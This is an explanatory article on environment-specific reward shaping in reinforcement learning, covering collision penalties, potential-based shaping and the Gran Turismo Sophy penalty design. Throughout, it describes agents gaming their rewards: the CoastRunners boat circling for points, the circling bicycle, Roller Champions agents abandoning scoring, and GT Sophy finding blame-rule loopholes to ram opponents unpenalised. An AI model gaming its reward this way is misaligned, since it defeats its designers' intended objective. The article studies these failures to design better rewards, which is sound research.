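# Environment-specific reward shaping to suppress exploitative play in reinforcement learning

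## Rewards, penalties and exploitative play

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a number called the reward. Training makes behaviour that earns more reward more frequent and gradually eliminates behaviour that earns less. Researchers use the method to train programs that play games, control robots and, more recently, write computer code. Its best-known weakness is that the behaviour that earns the most reward is sometimes not what the designer intended. For example, a program trained to race cars may learn to ram opponents because it saves time. A common remedy is to subtract points from the reward for every collision and train the program again.

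Reward shaping means adding terms to a reward to change what a program learns or how fast it learns. The shaping is environment-specific when the added terms refer to objects or events in one particular environment, as a collision penalty refers to cars. Such a penalty is quick to write and may work well in the game the designer chose it for, but its effect on another track, against other opponents or under another learning algorithm is harder to predict.

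### Agents, rewards and policies

The learning program is the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. At each step the agent observes the environment's state (for example, the positions and speeds of the cars) and chooses an action. The environment then enters a new state and the agent receives a reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, writes the reward for taking action a in state s as R(s, a). The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A policy may always choose the same action in a given state, or it may be stochastic, drawing the action at random with fixed odds.

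The agent's aim is a large total over time, and most formulations count later rewards for less than earlier ones. They do this with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the reward once for every step of delay. The result is the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

In *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024) describe an agent that moves across a board of squares and receives 10 for reaching the goal and −1 for reaching any other square. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a route of three moves returns −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2, and a route of five moves returns about 3.1. The agent will therefore learn to take the short route, although the designer never explicitly told it to hurry. The discount factor also affects which route the agent learns. Murphy works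 through a similar board on which only the goal gives a reward. With γ = 0, the agent considers only its next reward, and with γ = 1, it has no reason to prefer a direct route over a detour that eventually reaches the goal.

Outcomes usually depend partly on chance, so researchers compare policies by their expected return, the average return over all possible outcomes. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return. A training algorithm searches for this policy but may well end with a worse one.

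### Exploiting other players and exploiting the reward

Exploitative play is behaviour that raises an agent's reward at the expense of other agents or of the intended objective. The intended objective is what the designer wants the agent to do, whether or not the reward function expresses it. For example, an agent in a fruit-gathering game exploits another player when it shoots its rival out of play and takes all the apples. In a boat race, an agent that circles the same few targets and never finishes exploits the reward function.

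Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) built the fruit-collecting game Gathering to study conflict between two learning agents in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. An apple is worth 1 point and grows back after a delay. Each player can also fire a beam, and two hits take the other player out of the game for a while. Neither player gains or loses points for a removal, so the only reason to shoot is to collect apples without competition while the other player is gone.

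Gathering is an example of a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all do so. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, describe this as a temptation to raise one's own payoff while reducing total welfare. The textbook case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. In the version Leibo and colleagues give, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), but two defectors get only a third of what two cooperators get. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) uses the word "exploitation" only for the outcome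 where a defector meets a cooperator. For games with more than two players, *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of test environments, compares what a cooperator and a defector earn at each possible number of cooperating partners, and requires that universal cooperation yield more than universal defection.

In a game like Gathering, however, no single action counts as defecting. Cooperation is a property of a whole policy, and it comes in degrees. Leibo and colleagues measured how often an agent fired its beam while both players were in the game. Under their definition, someone has to choose cut-off values on such a scale to sort policies into cooperative and defecting ones. A designer who wants to penalise aggression faces the same choice, since the penalty must be tied to something a computer can count.

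An agent that has lost all its aggression may also be easily exploited by a partner that is still aggressive. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) addresses both problems together by examining how an agent that learns only from its own reward can sustain cooperation and still resist exploitation. Lerer and Peysakhovich built agents that begin by cooperating, respond when a partner takes advantage of them, and then try to resume cooperating.

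The boat race belongs to the other kind of exploitative play, reward hacking, in which the agent scores well without doing what the designer intended. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by the AI company, describes what happened in the video game CoastRunners. The game pays points for hitting targets along the course and pays nothing directly for progress around it. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, went the wrong way and crashed into other boats, and it still scored on average 20 percent more than human players did. (The crashes are a reminder that one policy can exploit the reward and harm other players at the same time.)

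Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally define reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if the true reward, which captures what the designer cares about, and the proxy, which the agent receives, rank some two policies in opposite orders. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the pair is not hackable. The robot may skip the kitchen, but increasing the proxy reward never leaves the owner worse off. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms (1 versus 0) but is worth less to the owner (1 versus 2).

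Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can choose any stochastic policy, any two reward functions that rank the policies differently are hackable, unless one of them scores every policy the same. If the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies, other unhackable pairs always exist. But their definition is strict, as they acknowledge. A pair counts as hackable if optimising the proxy could ever reduce the true reward, however unlikely or small the reduction. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also objects that knowing a pair is hackable does not settle whether the policy that training produces is harmful or beneficial. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical test, which counts a policy trained on the proxy as reward hacking when it earns less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving.

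### Penalties, constraints and general objectives

A designer's most direct response to exploitative play is a tailored penalty, which subtracts reward when a specific event occurs in that one environment. Collision penalties in racing games, for example, replace the original reward r with r − c on each step when the agent hits an opponent. The penalty weight c sets the size of the penalty relative to the agent's other rewards and penalties.

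Murphy also describes shaping as adding an extra term to the original reward, and warns that this term can change which policy is best. In his example, a football-playing agent gets a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. Potential-based shaping, which adds the discounted change in a number assigned to each state, does not change which policy is best. Ibrahim and colleagues at one point limit the word "shaping" to changes that preserve the optimal policy, though elsewhere in their survey they also count added incentives and penalties. The wider sense is the useful one for exploitative play, because a penalty that preserves the optimal policy doesn't help if that policy is ramming.

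A constraint limits an unwanted event without including it in the reward. For instance, the designer might allow one collision in every five races, and the agent is trained to drive as fast as possible within that limit. The designer has to decide how many collisions are tolerable instead of how many seconds of lap time each one is worth.

Whether a penalty can always replace a hard limit is part of an older dispute about reward. The reward hypothesis holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number. On that view, a suitable penalty weight is always enough. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) replies to an essay by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton. It quotes their claim that one number can represent "weighted combinations of objectives" and argues against relying on it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single number rules out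 goals that contain incomparable or incommensurable values. A race organiser who thinks that no lap time makes up for a deliberate crash holds a value of that sort. The organiser could set the penalty weight c so high that no lap time would offset it in practice, but an accidental brush with another car would then incur the same penalty. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the requirements that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, and so fully supports neither side.

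The remaining response is a general-purpose objective, such as "Do not leave the other players worse off", which a designer can state without naming the objects or events of a particular environment. Nobody then has to anticipate ramming in one game and apple-hoarding in the next. After the boat episode, OpenAI suggested training on many similar games to infer a "common sense" reward, which would favour finishing the race because racing games usually have that goal. However, a general objective can still produce the wrong reward in a particular environment. In the same post, OpenAI warned that an agent that has seen many games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road matters little in a new setting where the stakes are much higher.

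### An illustration with three policies

The range of penalties that produces the intended behavior can be narrow, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Suppose a racing agent has three policies. The exploitative policy earns 10 and always makes contact with an opponent. The fair policy earns 6 and makes contact with probability 0.2. The timid policy hangs back, earns 4 and never makes contact. The designer wants fair racing and subtracts c for a contact.

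The exploitative policy is now worth 10 − c, the fair one 6 − 0.2c and the timid one 4. Fair play beats exploitation when 6 − 0.2c > 10 − c, or c > 5. It beats timidity when 6 − 0.2c > 4, or c < 10. Fair play is therefore the best policy for any penalty weight between 5 and 10, and a designer might reasonably choose 7.

At c = 5.5, toward the lower end of that range, the fair policy scores 4.9, the exploitative one 4.5 and the timid one 4. If the designer would rather have a timid driver than a dangerous one, this reward is still hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, because it ranks those two policies in the wrong order. That matters whenever training stops short of the best policy. Only a weight between 6 and 10 puts all three in the designer's order.

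The same penalty, c = 7, now applies in two new levels. In the first, ramming earns 15 instead of 10, perhaps because the track is narrow and a blocked rival cannot get past. The second is so crowded that even a fair driver makes contact half the time.

| Level | Exploitative | Fair | Timid | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no penalty | 10 | 6 | 4 | Exploitative |
| Original, c = 7 | 3 | 4.6 | 4 | Fair |
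| Ramming pays 15, c = 7 | 8 | 4.6 | 4 | Exploitative |
| Crowded track, c = 7 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | Timid |

The penalty is too weak to deter ramming on the narrow track, but on the crowded track it punishes fair drivers so heavily for unavoidable contact that the agent earns the most reward by not really racing.

Choosing c separately for each level fixes this only in some cases. If the reward for ramming were 12, for example, a weight of 8 would make fair play best, with a score of 4.4 against 4 for both ramming and timid play. On the crowded track, no value of c works, because c would have to be above 8 for fair play to beat exploitation and below 4 for it to beat timidity. The narrow track has the same problem, since c would have to be above 11.25 and below 10.

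On the crowded track, an agent that flipped a coin before each race, ramming on heads and hanging back on tails, would earn 7 on average and make contact half the time. The fair policy makes contact just as often but earns less, so the coin-flipper scores higher whatever the penalty for contact. The coin-flipper's average score can't exceed that of the better of its two policies, so for any given penalty, either ramming or hanging back must also score higher than fair play.

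If the agent must commit to one of the three policies, a constraint of at most one contact in every two races rules out ramming on the crowded track and leaves fair play as the best choice, which no penalty could achieve. If the agent can choose among the policies at random, it can earn its 7 within the same limit, and the constraint loses its advantage over a penalty.

### Transfer of a reward design and transfer of a policy

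The word "transfer" is used for two different tests. A designer can put the same penalty into a new level and train again, which tests the reward design, or run the finished policy in the new level without further training, which tests the policy. The two tests can give quite different results.

Suppose the designer runs the fair policy from the original level, without further training, on the narrow track where ramming earns 15. If it drives there as it did before, it still earns 6 and makes contact one time in five. Ramming now earns more, but this doesn't change the policy's behavior because it is no longer learning. The policy has transferred well to a level where the reward design failed. On the crowded track, the same policy keeps racing and makes contact half the time, whereas an agent retrained there under the penalty would avoid all contact but hardly compete.

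Real policies may not transfer so well to new situations. In goal misgeneralisation, a policy still appears to pursue a goal there but earns a low true reward. This can happen because of what the policy learned, even if the reward function was correct. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* credits a semi-formal version of the definition of goal misgeneralisation to Di Langosco and colleagues, and notes that they did not specify how low the reward must be.

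Gathering provides some evidence about retraining. Leibo and colleagues kept the reward fixed at 1 per apple and trained agents for 40 million steps in versions of the game that differed in how fast apples grew back and how long players stayed out after being shot. The agents learned highly aggressive policies when apples were scarce or the absence was long, and fired less when apples were plentiful or the absence was short. These experiments had no penalty for shooting, so they cannot show a penalty failing. They do show that the gain from exploitation, which rose from 10 to 15 in the illustration, can change considerably while the reward function stays the same.

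Changing the learning algorithm can have a similar effect, even if the level stays the same. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, observe that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. In the original level of the illustration, a weak learner that never discovers ramming will settle on fair play without any penalty, because 6 is more than 4. Its designer might conclude that the reward was sound. A reward design is brittle if it tends to fail after a small change in the environment, the partners or the algorithm, and good results under one algorithm are weak evidence that it is not brittle. Skalse and colleagues mention a case from Half-Cheetah, a widely studied simulated running task, in which better optimisation found a cartwheeling gait that outscored earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

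## The circling bicycle: what added rewards can and cannot change

Designers sometimes create an exploit themselves by adding a term to the original reward that is meant only to speed up learning. The best-known case comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent first to keep a simulated bicycle upright and then to ride it to a goal.

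*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes the balancing task. At each step the agent received the bicycle's lean, the speed and acceleration of that lean, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It chose how hard to twist the handlebars and whether to shift its weight to one side. Its only feedback was a penalty for falling over. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides covered 7 metres. On average, an agent fell about 500 times before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds, when the researchers stopped the training.

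Riding to a goal is harder, because a penalty for falling carries no information about direction and an agent that wanders at random is unlikely to reach a distant target by luck. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal, but at first they did not penalise it for driving away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, quotes their account of the result: the agent rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On one side of each circle it approached the goal and collected reward, and on the other side it moved away at no cost. (Some twenty years later, other researchers trained a single agent with newer algorithms to balance and reach a target without any shaping.)

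Klassen reduces the problem to four squares in a row, with the goal beyond the last one. Each move between squares gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move to the right between squares. Such a move now gives 2, while a move to the left still gives −1, so a step forward and a step back together give 1. Riding straight from the first square to the goal gives a total of 106, but the total from stepping back and forth grows without limit.

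The designer can fix this by subtracting 3 from the reward for every move to the left. A step forward and a step back then earn 2 − 4 = −2, the same total as before the designer added any rewards.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) reports the failure that Murphy also describes, in a football-playing robot with a bonus for touching the ball. There too, the agent could repeat a rewarded event without ever losing the reward it had gained.

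### Why potential-based payments cancel

Ng and colleagues turned the repair into a general rule. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s. In a navigation task it might be minus the distance to the goal. Each time the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives, on top of its ordinary reward, the payment

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Their theorem is that a policy is optimal with these payments if and only if it is optimal without them. The potential does not have to be a good guess about which states are valuable. A bad guess may slow learning down, but it leaves the best policy where it was.

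The reason is visible in a run of three moves, from s₀ through s₁ and s₂ to s₃. Later payments count for less, so the total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

Multiplying out the brackets gives

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel, and so do the two in Φ(s₂). What remains is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). A sum that collapses in this way is called a telescoping sum, and after n moves it comes to

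γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The second term depends only on where the agent started, which its policy does not control. The first term depends on where the agent ends up, so it could still affect which policy is best. In a task that never ends, this term shrinks to zero as n grows if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, the designer has to set the potential of every terminal state to zero. Otherwise the agent keeps a leftover reward that may vary with how it finished. If a ditch that ends the ride had a potential of 9 and the goal had a potential of 0, an undiscounted agent would earn 9 extra for riding into the ditch.

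Once the first term is gone, the shaped return of every policy equals its original return minus Φ(s₀). Subtracting the same number from every return does not change how the policies rank. As Klassen points out, this holds for bad policies as well as the best one, so a policy that is nearly optimal with the shaping is also nearly optimal without it.

The discount factor used to compute the added rewards must also match the one in the agent's return. Suppose an agent discounts at 0.95 but the designer computes the added rewards with γ = 1. The agent receives 3 for moving from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 3, and loses 3 for moving back one step later, which it counts as 2.85. Each round trip therefore gains it 0.15, so circling is again rewarded, as it was for the bicycle, though only slightly. Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020), in *SAT-MARL*, had this mismatch in most of their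 experiments with a simulated factory, where up to eight agents carried items between machines. They judged its practical effect negligible. They also applied a penalty of 0.1 per step, which would more than cancel the gain in the example above.

Although potential-based rewards cancel out, they are useful because of their timing. An agent rewarded only at a distant goal has to reach it by chance before it can learn anything, whereas potential-based rewards give it a hint at every step. Ng and colleagues tested this in a grid where a move went in the intended direction 80 percent of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Each step gave a reward of −1. Their potential was the negative of a rough estimate of the steps remaining, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Potentials of this sort substantially reduced learning time.

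Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, recall that for an agent that keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each state, potential-based shaping is equivalent to starting the table with different values, so the agent begins with better or worse guesses about the same task.

### What the converse claims

Ng and colleagues also prove that the potential form is necessary, in a particular sense. If an added reward does not have this form, there are environments in which it makes a suboptimal policy look best. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant is harmless too, but that is a change of scale and adds nothing.)

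The undiscounted case shows why. If the added rewards do not come from a potential, then some pair of states is connected by two routes with different total added rewards, say 5 on the first and 3 on the second. Suppose the original reward is higher by 1 on the second route. The added rewards outweigh that difference, so the agent switches to the first route, which is worse under the original reward. A potential rules this out because the total added reward depends only on the start and end states.

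This statement is about what could happen in some environment, so an ordinary penalty need not change the best policy in every environment. In the racing illustration with three policies, a penalty of 1 for contact is not potential-based, yet ramming remains the best policy, with 9 against 5.8 for fair driving. The abstract of the 1999 paper includes the same qualification, that other changes may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) covers the case where the task is known, and characterises the full set of reward changes that preserve its optimal policies.

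The necessity result therefore matters most to a designer who does not know which environments the reward will be used in. The telescoping sum does not depend on the track's layout, the bicycle's physics or the odds of any outcome, so a potential-based term written for one level also does not change which policy is best on any other level with the same kinds of state. No other kind of added term can be guaranteed in advance to do this. The guarantee covers only which policy is best.

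### Exploits that the shaping did not create

Because of that limitation, potential-based shaping cannot remove an exploit that was already the best policy under the original reward. In the racing illustration, ramming earned 10 and fair driving 6. If the starting grid has a potential of 2, shaping lowers these to 8 and 4. Any other potential also changes both by the same amount, so ramming stays ahead by 4.

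A designer might try to get around this by building the collision penalty into the potential. Suppose every state in which the agent is touching another car has a potential of −7, and every other state has a potential of 0. Without discounting, the agent loses 7 when it makes contact and gains 7 when the cars separate, so it receives no net penalty for ramming.

Suppose the designer then adds a marker to the state, so that a car that has hit someone keeps its potential of −7 for the rest of the race. The agent now has to wait until the finish for its refund, but it still gets one because the potential there must be zero. If the designer withholds the refund, a large enough penalty will deter ramming, but it is then an ordinary penalty, which the theorem doesn't cover.

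The bicycle and the CoastRunners boat both went in circles, but for different reasons. The bicycle circled because of the reward that Randløv and Alstrøm had added, and a potential-based version of that reward would have removed the incentive to circle. The boat circled because the game itself rewarded hitting the targets in the lagoon. A bonus for progress along the course, with an equal penalty for going backwards, would not have changed how rewarding the lagoon was relative to finishing the race.

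Potential-based shaping also cannot remove reward hacking as Skalse and colleagues define it, because it leaves all policies in their original order. If the original reward and the designer's true reward rank two policies differently, the shaped reward and the true reward do too.

In practice, shaping might still keep an agent out of the lagoon. Training often stops at a policy that is good but not the best. With a bonus for progress, the boat could learn to finish before it discovers the targets, and might then settle on finishing. But this would depend on luck, because circling would still score higher and a longer run or a more thorough algorithm could find it.

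Deterring an optimal exploit therefore requires changing the objective by adding a reward that deliberately alters how the policies rank. The theorem doesn't show how to choose that reward. For the racing agent, it can't be used to work out that the penalty weight should lie between 5 and 10, or that the same weight will produce timid driving on a crowded track. The designer has to determine these things by using knowledge of the particular game or by training agents and watching them.

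### Several agents learning at once

With more than one agent, there is usually no single best policy, because what is best for each agent depends on what the others do. Researchers instead look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to multiple agents, showing that potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves this for games in which one player's gain need not be another's loss, a class that includes social dilemmas.

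The argument follows from the single-agent case. When the policies of all the other agents are fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary one-agent problem, and shaping shifts the return of each of its policies by the same amount. The agent therefore gains exactly as much from any deviation as it did before shaping.

The result implies that no choice of potential makes cooperation stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If shaping lowers all of a player's payoffs by 1, defecting against a cooperator earns 3 instead of 4, and cooperating earns 2 instead of 3. Against a defector, defecting now earns 0 and cooperating earns −1. Defecting is still better by 1 in both cases, so mutual defection remains the only equilibrium.

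But many games have several equilibria, and shaping can affect which one the agents learn. Suppose two robots meet repeatedly in a corridor. If both keep right, they pass easily. If both keep left, they can still pass, but one has to squeeze round a pillar. Each convention is an equilibrium, because a robot that switches sides alone causes a collision. A potential that favours the right-hand side early in training may lead both robots to the better convention, and a poorly chosen one may lead them to the worse. In the one-agent theorem, it doesn't matter which optimal policy is learned, because all of them earn the same return, but two equilibria can earn very different returns.

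In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko therefore credit shaping with improving both how fast a group of agents learns and how well it finally performs. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* tested shaping in KeepAway, a simulated football exercise in which one team tries to keep the ball from another. Its shaping schemes encouraged players to keep a minimum distance from teammates or to take on particular roles. Ritz and colleagues, summarizing this line of work, are more guarded. They say performance may go up or down, depending on the scenario and the hints the designer builds into the potential.

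Potential-based shaping can help agents find a cooperative equilibrium if the game already has one, but it cannot create one or guarantee that agents will reach it.

### The skaters who stopped playing

Game companies often want agents that play in a certain style, which the theorem rules out. In *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions*, Iskander, Alonso and colleagues (2020) trained agents for a sports game in which two teams of three skate around an oval arena. A team has to carry the ball through a series of checkpoints before it may shoot at the goal. The agents earned 0.05 times the checkpoint's number for each checkpoint and 2 for each point scored. When one team earned a reward, the other could receive a penalty.

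The developers also wanted the agents to skate on the walls of the arena, so they gave the player carrying the ball a bonus that rose with the player's height on the wall, to a maximum of 0.003. An agent would have to collect that maximum about 667 times to match a single point, but the agents gave up scoring and skated on the wall. Iskander and colleagues remark that the training was technically successful, since the agents maximised their rewards. A bonus for passing the ball failed in a similar way.

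The small bonus was probably so powerful for two reasons. The agents could collect it immediately, whereas a goal required a long sequence of correct moves. Each training episode also ended when a team scored, so after a goal the agents could collect no more bonuses in that episode.

It is less clear whether wall-skating was the best policy under the new reward, because that depends on the discount factor, which Iskander and colleagues do not report. If an agent could collect the full bonus at every step forever, the discounted total would be 0.3 at a discount factor of 0.99, far less than the value of a goal within easy reach, but 3 at a discount factor of 0.999. At 0.99, the bonus may have distracted the agents from a better policy that they had not yet learned, while at 0.999 it may have changed which policy was best.

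A potential-based version would have rewarded the agents for climbing the wall and penalized them for coming down. That would have removed the incentive to stay up there, and with it any lasting reason to use the wall. Designers of a racing agent for Gran Turismo later used a similar symmetry for overtaking, rewarding the agent for gaining ground on an opponent and penalizing it for losing ground, but they wanted the progress itself. The Roller Champions developers wanted the agents to spend time on the wall, which a potential-based reward cannot encourage.

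They dropped both bonuses and went back to rewarding only progress towards winning. The agents then started using the walls on their own to get away from opponents, and learned coordinated passing after about 30 million steps of training.

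## Racing etiquette in Gran Turismo: penalties for collisions

The developers of Roller Champions could drop a bonus that went wrong because wall-skating was only a matter of style. Ramming by a racing agent is harder to deal with, because its developers need to stop it and potential-based shaping cannot do that. Sony AI, a research company within the Sony group, faced this problem with Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy), an agent it trained to beat the best human players of the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. Human referees would penalise unfair driving in the races. Project leader Peter Wurman admitted on the Gran Turismo website that the team had underestimated how hard it would be to keep the agent from being either aggressive or timid.

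### What the agent observes and what the stewards judge

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that acts ten times a second. It receives a map of the road ahead and the position, velocity and acceleration of its own car and nearby cars, then chooses how hard to accelerate or brake and how far to steer. The game also sends a flag when two cars touch, but the flag doesn't show who caused the contact.

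In a race, referees called stewards decide whether a collision deserves a penalty. They accept a small amount of accidental contact and consider context, such as how a bump affected the other car a moment later. A driver who receives a penalty must slow to 100 km/h in certain zones of the track. The rules are ambiguous and the judgements partly subjective, so the developers had no formula for the behaviour they wanted and had to approximate it using contact flags, positions and speeds.

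GT Sophy raced on three tracks. It drove a fast road car at Dragon Trail Seaside and a GT3-class race car at Lago Maggiore. The third track was the Circuit de la Sarthe, home of the Le Mans 24-hour race, where the cars could exceed 300 km/h.

### Rewards for speed, position and staying on the road

The reward was a weighted sum of several terms. Wurman and colleagues tuned the weights by hand, separately for each track. The table gives the terms that do not concern collisions, before weighting.

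| Term | Amount on each step | Tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Course progress | l′ − l, or 0 while off course | All |
| Off-course penalty | −(o′ − o)v′² | Seaside, Maggiore |
| Off-course penalty | −(o′ − o)v′, doubled in the first and final chicanes | Sarthe |
| Wall penalty | −(w′ − w)v′² | All |
| Tyre-slip penalty | −Σ min(ρ′, 1) × θ′, summed over four tyres | Seaside, Maggiore |
| Passing bonus | Σ (d − d′), summed over nearby opponents | All |

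Here l is the car's distance along the centre line in metres, o its total time off course, w its total time touching a wall and v its speed in km/h. ρ and θ are the sizes of each tyre's slip ratio and slip angle, and d is each opponent's distance ahead of the agent. A prime marks the value after the step. The passing bonus counts only opponents up to 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind.

The effect of a reward term can depend on the track, as the off-course penalty shows. According to Sony AI's *Training the World's Fastest Gran Turismo Racer*, an agent trained at Sarthe without the penalty learned to cut corners, an exploit that made its laps faster but would have added 28 seconds in game penalties. At Maggiore, Wurman and colleagues found that agents trained without the penalty averaged 115.07 seconds a lap, compared with 114.47 for agents trained with it, and stayed within the track limits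 on 90 percent of laps instead of 98.

They also tried a fixed penalty for every step, which is about the simplest way to encourage fast laps and includes nothing specific to the track. Laps averaged more than 130 seconds, compared with 114.47 seconds under the progress reward.

When rewarded only for progress, however, the agent learned to follow a fast opponent at a safe distance rather than risk a crash. The passing bonus gave it a reason to overtake by rewarding it for gaining ground. The developers also took that reward back when the agent lost ground, to keep it from accumulating reward by repeating a loop, as the bicycle agent did.

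As with shaping computed at the wrong discount factor, the later penalty does not fully cancel the earlier reward. GT Sophy discounts by 0.9896 per step, so an agent that gains 10 metres and loses them ten seconds (100 steps) later still has a net discounted reward of about 6.5, before weighting. Keeping the 10 metres would earn more, but even a short-lived pass earns more than no pass.

This may partly explain why GT Sophy, as Wurman and colleagues noticed, took the first chance to overtake on a straight, sometimes leaving its opponent enough road to use the slipstream and pass it back. In the *Peer Review File*, J. Christian Gerdes, who refereed their paper for *Nature*, similarly suspected that three GT Sophy cars running close together had fallen behind because the reward measured passing over too short a time.

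### From penalising every collision to assigning blame

Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how the collision penalties changed. In the first tests against skilled drivers at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes Gran Turismo, the agent was penalized for every collision, whoever caused it. It was sometimes far too cautious, braking near other cars and giving way when they approached. A human opponent who noticed this could have used it to push the agent aside.

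To show the effect more clearly, the team trained an agent with very large collision penalties. The agent stopped racing and reliably avoided collisions by pulling over to the side of the road, waiting for everyone else to pass and then driving round the track alone.

The obvious remedy was to penalise the agent only for collisions that it caused. The team considered training a separate program to identify the driver at fault, using collisions that people had judged, but it had too few labelled examples. Instead, the team wrote rules by hand, drawing on the examples it had and on conversations with stewards. It tried several versions of the rules, but the agent found ways to hit an opponent without being penalised in every version.

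Sony AI does not list the loopholes, but one could arise if the car behind at the moment of contact were always considered at fault. An agent could pull half a length ahead of its rival and then swerve across, and the rival would be penalized. The developers could add a clause about swerving, but then they would have to define a swerve, and the agent might learn to squeeze the rival off the road just gradually enough that the move didn't count as one.

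Wurman and colleagues report that attempts to model blame more precisely still produced policies that stewards and test drivers found much too aggressive. Just over a week before GT Sophy's first public event on 2 July 2021, the developers ran another internal test, in which the agents shoved opponents out of the way and blocked them when they tried to pass. The feedback was that such agents would be thrown out of a real event for poor sportsmanship.

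### A small penalty for any contact and larger ones for worse contact

In the remaining week, the team combined the two approaches. It brought back a penalty for every collision, but made it small, and added larger penalties for the worst kinds of contact.

The any-collision penalty is

−max cᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 if the agent is in a collision with opponent i and 0 otherwise. Taking the maximum means that hitting two cars at once costs the same as hitting one.

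The rear-end penalty is

−Σ cᵢ fᵢ ‖v − vᵢ‖²

where fᵢ is 1 if opponent i is in front of the agent and 0 otherwise, and v and vᵢ are the velocities of the agent and the opponent. Because the difference in velocity is squared, running into a car while travelling 20 km/h faster than it costs four times as much as doing so at 10 km/h faster. A light touch between cars at nearly the same speed costs almost nothing beyond the any-collision penalty.

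The unsporting-collision penalty, which the team used only at Sarthe, is

−max uᵢ

where uᵢ is 1 for an unsporting collision with opponent i. A collision counts as unsporting if the agent rear-ends or sideswipes an opponent on a straight. It also counts if it happens in a curve, unless the opponent ran into the agent from behind.

The developers combined the three penalties in a weighted sum. None of them fully determines who was at fault. An agent receives the rear-end penalty even if the car in front brakes for no good reason, and it receives the any-collision penalty even when another car drives into it.

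Sony AI credits the any-collision penalty, the least precise of the three, with closing the loopholes. Precision had made the loopholes possible, because a rule that assigns blame penalizes only some collisions. An agent that gains from contact will learn to get into the unpenalized kind, which it can't do when all contact is penalized.

The penalty for every contact could be small because it only has to outweigh the extra benefit of shoving over driving cleanly. As a hypothetical example, suppose a clean pass is worth 2 to the agent, a shove is worth 3, and a blame rule subtracts 5 for any shove it catches. A shove that the rule misses is then the agent's best option. If every contact also subtracts 1.5, that shove is worth only 1.5, and the clean pass is better.

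The larger penalties are still necessary. A violent shove worth 6 would be worth 4.5 after the small penalty, still more than the clean pass. If the blame rule also applies, its value falls to −0.5. A single penalty big enough to deter that shove would have to exceed 4, but the agent would then lose more than 4 for every accidental touch, which is how the earlier agents became timid.

The scheme would fail if a shove that the blame rule misses were worth 4 instead of 3. After the small penalty, the shove would still be worth 2.5, which would reopen the loophole.

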